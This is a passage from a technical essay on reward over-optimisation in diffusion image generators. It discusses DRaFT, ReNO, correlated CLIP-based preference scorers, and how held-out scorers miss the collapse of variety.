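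The fine-tuning is also brief. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps, which took less than an hour on eight graphics cards. Much of what CLIP had learned, including its non-robust features, probably remains after so little training.

### DRaFT: changing the generator's weights

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, use the scorer's gradient to retrain the generator itself. Their method, DRaFT, works as follows:

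1. The program picks a prompt, draws random noise and runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 sampling steps.
2. The scorer rates the finished picture instead of a clean-image estimate.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the scorer, the decoder and some or all of the sampling steps to the generator's weights.
4. The program changes the weights to raise the score, then starts again with new prompts and noise.

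After training, the generator no longer needs the scorer and is as fast as before.

To save memory, DRaFT leaves the original weight matrices $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction to each, a technique called LoRA:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\, B A$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, they together contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 during training, but a user can lower it afterwards to weaken the effect.

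Sending the gradient through all 50 sampling steps gave worse results than using only the last few, because the gradients grew out of control. Training on HPS v2 raised the average HPS v2 score from 0.270 to 0.303 with all 50 steps and to 0.347 with the last step alone. Xu and colleagues had found the opposite with an earlier method, ReFL: training on only the last step was very unstable and gave bad results, so they picked a late step at random. The two set-ups differ in several ways, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

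The best version, which scores 0.354, twice adds fresh noise to the finished picture and removes it, then sums the gradients. This resembles augmentation averaging, though Clark and colleagues use it to speed up training.

### What builds up in shared weights

In the CLIP searches, averaging over crops cancelled what was specific to one crop and kept what all crops shared. DRaFT should do the same across training pictures. The larger runs used 16 pictures at each of 10,000 steps, 160,000 in all, and each picture changed the same weights. A feature that raises the score in every picture therefore builds up at every step, while a pattern that fools the scorer in only one picture has almost no chance to build up.

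The failures that Clark and colleagues describe fit this well. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on the names of 45 animals, using an aesthetic predictor as the scorer. This predictor is a small network on top of CLIP that rates a picture's appearance without using the prompt. The pictures improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images. Randomly switching off as much as 95 per cent of the predictor didn't prevent this. Adding a reward for variety made the pictures more varied, but they were overly stylised.

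HPS v2 made the pictures more colourful and less photographic. The generator sometimes added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When Clark and colleagues used plain CLIP similarity as the reward, the score rose but the pictures got worse after many steps.

The scores overstate the quality of these pictures, but most aren't adversarial images in the sense used here because people can still recognise the subject. A faint pattern that raised the score of every picture would also build up in the weights, but Clark and colleagues didn't look for one.

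Their results allow a rough check with a second scorer. A generator trained on PickScore reached an HPS v2 score of 0.287, compared with 0.270 for the original generator and 0.354 for the one trained directly on HPS v2. Training on PickScore therefore produced only about a fifth of the HPS v2 gain that direct training did. Some of the difference is probably legitimate, since the two scorers were trained on different people's judgments of different pictures, but a gap this large suggests that much of the direct gain was specific to HPS v2.

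Clark and colleagues also trained on HPS v2, measured PickScore, and compared three ways to limit over-optimisation: stopping training early, penalising departures from the original generator's predictions (usually called KL regularisation), and lowering $\alpha$ after training. Lowering $\alpha$ worked best, and they used $\alpha = 0.75$ for their showcase pictures.

### A mouse with a cat's fur

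In another experiment, they replaced the preference scorer with a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. They prompted Stable Diffusion for a bear, a dog or a mouse and trained it until the classifier labeled its images "cat".

The animals took on cat-like fur and markings but mostly kept their shapes. Geirhos and colleagues' cat with elephant skin had a similar mismatch between shape and texture, but here a gradient search found the texture without anyone choosing it. If people still see a mouse, the result is an adversarial image, although the change is easy to see. The result also fits the argument about shared weights, because fur works in every picture.

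Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier is biased towards texture. They are probably right, but their set-up favours this result. The prompt still asked for a mouse at every sampling step, which made the shape harder to change than the texture. Their evidence is also limited to a few example pictures.

### ReNO: changing the starting noise

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and searches for better starting noise for each picture. It uses one-step generators, which other researchers have trained to imitate a diffusion model in a single pass, so the gradient has to go back through only one pass. Wallace's earlier method optimised the noise of a 50-step model and took about 20 minutes per picture in the paper's comparison, while ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds.

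In structure this is the BigGAN search again, with the noise $\varepsilon$ as the latent code. Each round generates a picture $G(\varepsilon, T)$, scores it and updates the noise:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \eta\, \nabla_\varepsilon \left[\lambda K(\varepsilon) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, s_i\big(T, G(\varepsilon, T)\big)\right]$$

The four scorers $s_i$ are ImageReward, HPS v2, PickScore and plain CLIP similarity. The program also limits the length of the gradient and carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. After 50 rounds it returns the highest-scoring picture it has generated.

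The term $K$ penalises unlikely noise:

$$K(\varepsilon) = (d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the noise, which is 16,384 for a 512×512-pixel picture in Stable Diffusion. Random noise of that size nearly always has a length within about 2 of 128, where $K$ is highest. The reasoning is that the generator learned to turn ordinary noise into plausible pictures, so keeping the noise ordinary should prevent bizarre ones.

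The penalty is weak, partly because it depends only on the noise's length. Noise in which every value is 1 also has a length of 128, so it avoids the penalty, although random sampling would never produce it. The penalty on unusual lengths is also mild. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a length of 138, about 14 standard deviations from normal, adds a penalty of about 1 point, while ImageReward scores mostly range from −2 to 2.

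Eyring and colleagues give no results without the penalty. In one test, they tried to make a picture of a car as blue or as red as possible. The car changed colour first and then the background began to change, but the picture didn't turn into a plain block of colour. The generator, the penalty and the small number of rounds could all have helped prevent this.

### One scorer or four

They tested the scorers separately on SD-Turbo. A question-answering network measured how well each picture matched its prompt by checking whether objects had the right colours and textures. The aesthetic predictor rated appearance.

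| Scorers followed | Colour | Texture | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.569 | 5.65 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.663 | 0.662 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.624 | 5.71 |
| HPS v2 | 0.644 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.733 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.747 | 5.70 |

CLIP similarity and ImageReward improved the match with the prompt but made the images look somewhat worse, while the combination improved both match and appearance. But ImageReward alone gave 95 per cent of the gain in colour. Part of that may be because the question-answering network and the network inside ImageReward are both BLIP models.

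A smaller comparison shows over-optimisation more directly. Following gradients from CLIP alone gave a higher CLIP score than following gradients from all four scorers (0.483 compared with 0.437). The colour score was lower (70 per cent compared with 82 per cent), so the extra CLIP score evidently didn't come from getting the colours right.

GenEval is a more independent check because it uses an object detector rather than a preference scorer. ReNO raised SD-Turbo's overall score from 0.49 to 0.62, and its score for prompts with two objects from 0.51 to 0.82. The other four generators gained between 0.08 and 0.14 overall. Most of this improvement is probably real, because faint patterns aimed at the four scorers are unlikely to make an unrelated detector detect a second object that isn't there.

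Eyring and colleagues also report results for ImageSelect, which uses no gradients. It generates several pictures from different noise and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. ImageSelect achieved 74 per cent of ReNO's gain in colour and 69 per cent of its gain in texture. Ordinary noise could therefore already produce better pictures, and ReNO's search found still better ones.

On about 1,000 prompts, people preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo 77 per cent of the time, and to the 50-step SDXL over 60 per cent of the time. With ReNO, the stronger one-step model HyperSDXL narrowly beat Stable Diffusion 3 (54 per cent). People preferred ReNO by a larger margin when asked about looks than when asked about fit with the prompt. GLIDE's test of CLIP guidance had found the reverse, so preference scorers seem to add information about appearance. The study didn't include pictures made with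 a single scorer, so it doesn't show that combining four produces pictures people like better.

ReNO also avoided DRaFT's loss of variety. With SD-Turbo, the average similarity between pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.770 to 0.712. This makes sense because each search starts from different noise, runs for only 50 rounds and doesn't change the model's weights. By the same reasoning, ReNO has less protection against patterns specific to one picture, since it never averages over pictures or uses augmented copies.

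### Scorers with a common ancestor

An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different errors. Three of ReNO's four scorers use CLIP ViT-H/14, either directly or after fine-tuning. If the errors of these three had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the formula given earlier for overlapping crops shows that averaging them would reduce the typical error by only 7 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if the errors were independent.

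These scorers are most likely to fail together when the misleading feature comes from a part of CLIP that fine-tuning did not change. Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers, so the first 12 are the same as in the original CLIP. If the output of layer 12 already represents a pattern of pixels as fur or brushwork, the later layers of both HPS v2 and plain CLIP receive the same misleading features. The two models are less likely to share a quirk that arises during preference training.

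ImageReward is the main safeguard in ReNO. It has about 62 per cent of the total weight once the scores are put on a common scale, so the ensemble depends less on CLIP than a count of its members suggests, but depends heavily on ImageReward's own quirks. Eyring and colleagues also ran ReNO without ImageReward, following only the three CLIP-based scorers. The ImageReward score still rose for 90 per cent of SD-Turbo's pictures and 81 per cent of SDXL-Turbo's. This is better evidence that the pictures improved than the same test with PickScore left out, because that test still followed HPS v2 and CLIP, which are closely related to PickScore. Clark and colleagues' use of PickScore to check training on HPS v2 has the same weakness.

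Scorers built on different base models can still share faults. BLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures on the internet, and all three preference scorers learned from quick human comparisons. If people tend to pick the more colourful of two pictures, every scorer will learn to reward colour, and a gradient search can then produce an image much more colourful than any those people saw.

### What held-out scorers miss

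Held-out preference scorers rate one picture at a time, so they can't detect that all the pictures have become alike. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measured this while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the first 30 training steps, the held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on one set of prompts, while a measure of variety among the pictures for each prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179. The usual test, a higher held-out score, would count this as an improvement, and DRaFT's near-identical animals might have passed that test too.

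*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse into recurring styles, colours and templates. KL regularisation slowed the collapse, but images from runs with and without it had similar faults once the runs reached comparable scores. That may be why Clark and colleagues found the KL penalty less useful than lowering $\alpha$.

In user studies reported in *GDRO* (2026), human judges also found that image quality can fall as the score rises. In one example from the paper, a generator rewarded for legible text made the lettering so large that it dominated the picture. The image earned a perfect score but lost detail and no longer fitted the prompt.

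These findings concern reward fine-tuning in general, so they don't isolate the effect of following a scorer's gradient. Reinforcement learning, which can use the reward's value without its gradient, also produces over-saturated colours and exaggerated features, according to *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026). Following the gradient may only produce the same faults sooner, or it may also produce faint patterns that trial and error would miss. Researchers could test this by training the same generator with both methods until the scores match, as *Explore or Converge?* (2026) does when it compares training methods at an aesthetic score of about 6. Human judges and a scorer not derived from CLIP or BLIP could then compare the images.
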